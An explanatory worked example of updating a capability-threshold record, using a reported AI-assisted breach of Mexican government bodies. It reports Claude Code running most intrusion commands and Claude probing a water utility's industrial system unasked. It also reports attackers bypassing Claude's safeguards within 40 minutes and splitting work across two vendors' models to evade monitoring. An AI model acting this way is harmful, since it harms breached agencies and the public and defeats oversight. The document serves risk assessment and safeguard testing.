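| Evidence grade | C: inferred from breaches by organised groups |
| Confidence | 70% that no lower tier reaches the cut-off |
| Expiry date | 1 March 2026 |

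The evidence is the weak point, because it describes typical attackers rather than the least capable ones who could succeed. The security company CloudSEK lists breaches claimed in 2024 by a small group calling itself Mexican Mafia, but does not mention AI. The claimed victims in March and April included the Oaxaca state police, an audit office in Veracruz and the Mexico City government. The group said a later breach of Mexico City's courts took 10 to 15 minutes because the systems were old and unpatched.

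Some of the victims dispute these claims, although CloudSEK says outsiders could verify several of them. If they are broadly true, the threshold was already too high when the maintainer wrote it, and part of any later reduction corrects that mistake rather than reflecting an effect of AI.

### The breach of Mexican government bodies

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, announced the breach on 25 February 2026, four days before the record was due to expire. Several of the named victims denied it, and Gambit had not yet published its technical report. The maintainer therefore opened a review and let the record lapse. Gambit published its full report on 10 April, and the maintainer finished the review on 24 April.

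#### Who and what

Accounts differ on how many organisations were breached. Bloomberg's story, republished in Claims Journal as *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), named eight: four state governments, the national tax authority and electoral institute, Mexico City's civil registry and a water utility in Monterrey. Gambit's April report counted nine, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. The industrial-security company Dragos, which helped Gambit investigate, counts 11 government organisations and a water utility in *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*.

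The tax authority and the electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media, and the state of Jalisco denied that attackers had entered its systems. Without these three, Bloomberg's list still has five bodies, which is enough for the entry.

The number of attackers is uncertain too. VPNCentral attributes the intrusion to "a single threat actor" in its summary of Gambit's April report, but Gambit had told Dark Reading in March that a small group, probably fewer than five people, was responsible. Gambit found no clear link to a state.

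According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, Gambit reported the theft of 195 million identities and tax records, 15.5 million vehicle records and several million property records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the first figure must include entries other than living residents, such as companies or duplicates. The tax authority says the identity and tax data did not come from its systems. Even if that is right, the vehicle records alone would exceed the entry's minimum of a million.

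#### What the AI systems did

Gambit attributes about 75% of the remote commands to Claude Code. It recovered 1,088 prompts that led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. The attacker also built a program that sent data from 305 servers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which turned it into 2,597 reports. Some of the reports contained plans for further attacks, so the number of reports is a poor measure of what the attacker actually did.

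Claude refused some requests throughout the campaign, but Live Science reports that the attackers got past its safeguards in only 40 minutes. Anthropic confirmed the bypass to Bloomberg and said it had banned the accounts. OpenAI said its tools had refused requests that broke its rules. OpenAI's statement and Gambit's account could both be true, since a model might refuse to help with an intrusion but still summarise files without detecting that they were stolen.

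#### How far to trust the account

Gambit had a commercial interest in the story, because it announced $61 million in funding on the same day, but the main facts have separate support. The security company Trend Micro found a server that the attackers had left exposed, with their conversations with the AI agent on it. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* reports that the attackers compromised six Mexican government entities between 27 December and 4 January, and matches the activity to Gambit's account. MITRE added the breach to ATT&CK version 20 as a campaign in October, but this is weaker support because the entry catalogues reported activity and isn't a second investigation.

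### What the evidence changes

Team size has the best support. Even Gambit's higher figure, fewer than five people, is below the old minimum of five. The new value is a range, one to four, because the maintainer is unsure of the exact number, so a policy should use the lower end.

The minimum time also needs to come down from three months, because the campaign ran for about seven weeks, from late December to mid-February. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* explains part of the difference, reporting that the attackers took hours to build tools that would traditionally have taken days or weeks. Nobody has established how long they prepared, so the record gives seven weeks for the intrusions and marks the preparation time as unknown.

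The old money value was mostly the cost of five to ten people, so it has lost its basis if one person can do the work. Because no investigator has reported what the attackers spent on AI services, the maintainer replaces the old value with "not assessed" rather than a low guess such as $500, which would look like a finding.

The model field changes from chat assistants to Claude Code and GPT-4.1. The attackers got around active safeguards, so the case is more relevant to ordinary attackers than a laboratory test with the safeguards switched off.

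The actor tier is the hardest field to decide, because a success rate can't be reliably estimated from one success. If 20 similar people tried and only this one succeeded, the rate would be 5%, well below the 20% cut-off. Under the evidence ladder, a confirmed incident can change a tier only if investigators have identified the attacker's skill and either the cut-off is very low or the number of attempts is known. Here the cut-off is not very low and the number of attempts is unknown, so the incident can't change the tier.

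### Two reviewers, two tiers

The maintainer asks two people to assess the tier separately, using Gambit's findings and the press coverage from before 24 April.

Reviewer A chooses "trained individual" and is 65% confident that this tier reaches the cut-off. Claude ran most of the remote commands and exploited only known weaknesses. The operator kept asking it where else to find identity data, which suggests little planning. The operator also left the conversations where Gambit could find them.

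Reviewer B chooses "expert team", though the team was probably one person, and gives the lower tier only 25%. The operator wrote about one prompt for every five commands, so the model had frequent direction. The operator also gave it a detailed playbook and connected two companies' models into one working system. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) reports that the attacker combined manual techniques with AI automation, and Reviewer B thinks the manual techniques may have been why the attack worked.

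Neither reviewer counts the more than 400 attack scripts as a sign of skill, because a model may have written them.

A and B disagree about what the operator contributed. A is probably right if the prompts mostly set goals, and B is probably right if they corrected technical mistakes that would otherwise have stopped the attack. Someone with access to the 1,088 prompts could have two raters sort a sample into those two groups. The maintainer doesn't have access, and averaging the two estimates to 45% would hide a disagreement that still needs to be resolved.

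The record therefore keeps both opinions with their reasons. The best estimate stays at "expert team" because the evidence isn't strong enough to change it. The precautionary value, which policies use, is the lower of the two tiers. This rule gives one cautious reviewer a lot of influence, so the maintainer requires both reviewers to state what evidence would change their minds.

Later analyses haven't settled the matter. Trend Micro found that the operator supervised the agent and interrupted it when it went wrong, which favours B. Dragos found that the techniques were all publicly known and that the operator had no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, which gives A some support.

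Two security companies reached opposite conclusions about activity connected to one server in a later campaign, which may or may not involve the same people. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, watched the attackers struggle to collect data and described "a fundamental lack of operational maturity", while CloudSEK called them a "well-resourced, operationally disciplined group". CloudSEK relied heavily on the tools it found on the server, and sophisticated tools are weaker evidence of skill now that a model can write them.

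### The new record

| Field | Record 2.0 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | GOV-07, definition unchanged | – |
| Actor tier, best estimate | Expert team, possibly one person | Illustrative judgement |
| Actor tier, precautionary | Trained individual | Illustrative judgement |
| Team size | 1–4 people; exact number unknown | Reported |
| Time | About seven weeks; preparation unknown | Reported |
| Money | Not assessed | No reported figure |
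| Compute | Commercial AI services; amount unknown | Reported |
| Access | No insider known; targets had known, unpatched flaws | Reported |
| Chance of success | At least 20% per campaign | Policy choice, unchanged |
| Model assumed | Claude Code and GPT-4.1, safeguards on but bypassed | Reported |
| As of | 15 February 2026 | Approximate end of the campaign, as reported |
| Evidence grade | C: inferred from one real campaign | Illustrative judgement |
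| Confidence that a trained individual reaches the cut-off | Reviewer A 65%; Reviewer B 25% | Illustrative judgement |
| Expiry date | 15 August 2026 | Illustrative judgement |

"Reported" means that investigators or journalists have published the value. Some of the named victims still deny the breach. The expiry date is six months after the campaign ended, not after the review. Trend Micro's report can raise confidence in the facts but can't postpone that date, because it describes the same intrusions.

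This is a major change, so the record goes from version 1.0 to 2.0, while the versions of the taxonomy and the scale stay the same. The changelog line reads:

> **GOV-07, record 2.0, 24 April 2026 (major).** This revision lowers the precautionary tier from expert team to trained individual. It reduces the team size from 5–10 people to 1–4 and the time from 3–6 months to about seven weeks, excluding preparation. It withdraws the money value and keeps the best-estimate tier. The revision is based on Gambit Security's report on the breach of Mexican government bodies. The old tier may already have been too high in 2025. The decision to release Model K in October 2025 needs to be re-examined.

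Model K and the taxonomy are both fictional. The sentence about 2025 is for auditors, who might otherwise attribute the whole change to AI.

The maintainer also sends a short notice to everyone in the register who uses the entry:

> From today, please assume that one trained person with a commercial AI agent may be able to break into several poorly patched government networks and steal records in bulk. Please check any test, safeguard or release rule that assumes an expert team, and any decisions you have made since record 1.0 lapsed on 1 March. The definition of GOV-07 is unchanged, and you don't need to reclassify old incidents. Our reviewers disagree about how skilled the attacker was, and the record includes both opinions. No other entry changes.

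### What the policies must re-examine

Suppose a developer's policy lets it release a model without extra cyber safeguards if the model would help only expert teams with GOV-07. That rule no longer justifies a release, and the lower value also applies to models under assessment. The developer has to decide whether to add safeguards now to Model K, which is already public. An auditor would still judge the October release by record 1.0.

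The developer also needs to change its evaluation. If security experts used the model to attack a practice network, the developer should repeat the test with people from the trained-individual tier. The network should contain several organisations with ordinary, known weaknesses, and the safeguards should be on.

A safeguard test that counts refusals of single requests would miss what happened in Mexico, where Claude refused repeatedly but the attackers still got through in 40 minutes. The test should give people hours to keep trying. Developers should also check whether their monitoring can detect bulk analysis of stolen records. The attackers split the work between two companies' models, so neither company could see all of it from its own accounts.

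Real policies may not have a rule that such a notice would change. OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't name an actor, and Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. For those companies, the revised record would be useful mainly for designing tests and monitoring.

### Whether the revision was right

#### Waiting for confirmation

Gambit had an interest in publicity and some of the alleged victims denied everything, so there was reason to wait longer. But they might never confirm a breach, since a government body has its own reasons to deny one. Waiting for MITRE would have taken until 13 October, 186 days after Gambit's full report, and an ATT&CK entry has no field for attacker skill.

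In April, Trend Micro found a second campaign, apparently by Portuguese speakers, that used AI agents in a similar way against financial organisations in Brazil. If the Mexican report had been false, developers who acted on it would have done some unnecessary testing. But leaving the policy's assumption of an expert team in place could have let them release a model without the safeguards it needed.

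The maintainer waited from February to April, which was reasonable because the old record had lapsed and nobody could rely on it in the meantime.

#### A new category instead of a new value

Adding an entry for "AI-assisted intrusion into government networks" would have left "expert team" in the old entry. It would also have made classification depend on whether investigators knew that the attacker used AI. In this case they knew because the attackers had left their conversations exposed. Otherwise, analysts might have filed the same breach under the old entry, so a count of AI-assisted intrusions would partly measure how careless attackers were.

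#### One case is not every network

The revision applies only to GOV-07, and mostly to poorly patched networks. Trend Micro saw the attackers fail against some well-secured victims because the agent could find no way further into the network.

The water utility case helps show how far to generalise. Claude identified a system connected to the utility's industrial controls without being asked to look for one, then tried and failed to get in. Dragos found no evidence that the attackers reached the controls. A separate entry for disrupting a water supply should therefore keep its tier, but its maintainer should review how much knowledge it assumes an attacker needs, because Claude supplied knowledge these attackers lacked.

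Similar reports about other targets don't justify extending the change either. VentureBeat describes a small group that used commercial AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries. Tribuna's *Una red vinculada a México usó Claude y Grok en ciberataques* (2026) reports attacks on more than 400 Latin American banks. Both are good reasons to review the entries for those harms, but they don't show how skilled an attacker must be to steal records from several government bodies.

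#### What would reverse it

The precautionary value could go back to "expert team" if a study of the prompts showed that the operator repeatedly supplied technical knowledge the model didn't have. It could also go back if the operator turned out to be an experienced intruder, although that would only remove this case as evidence for the lower tier, since a less skilled person might still have succeeded.

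A trial would be stronger evidence. If 15 trained individuals used current models to try the attack on realistic copies of such networks, and none succeeded, their true success rate would probably be below 20%.

The Mexican bodies could also show that the records came from older leaks and that nobody had entered their networks. If they did, and could explain the conversations Trend Micro found, the maintainer would have to withdraw the evidence altogether. The tier would then become "not assessed" instead of returning to "expert team", because record 1.0 has expired and its evidence was already weak.
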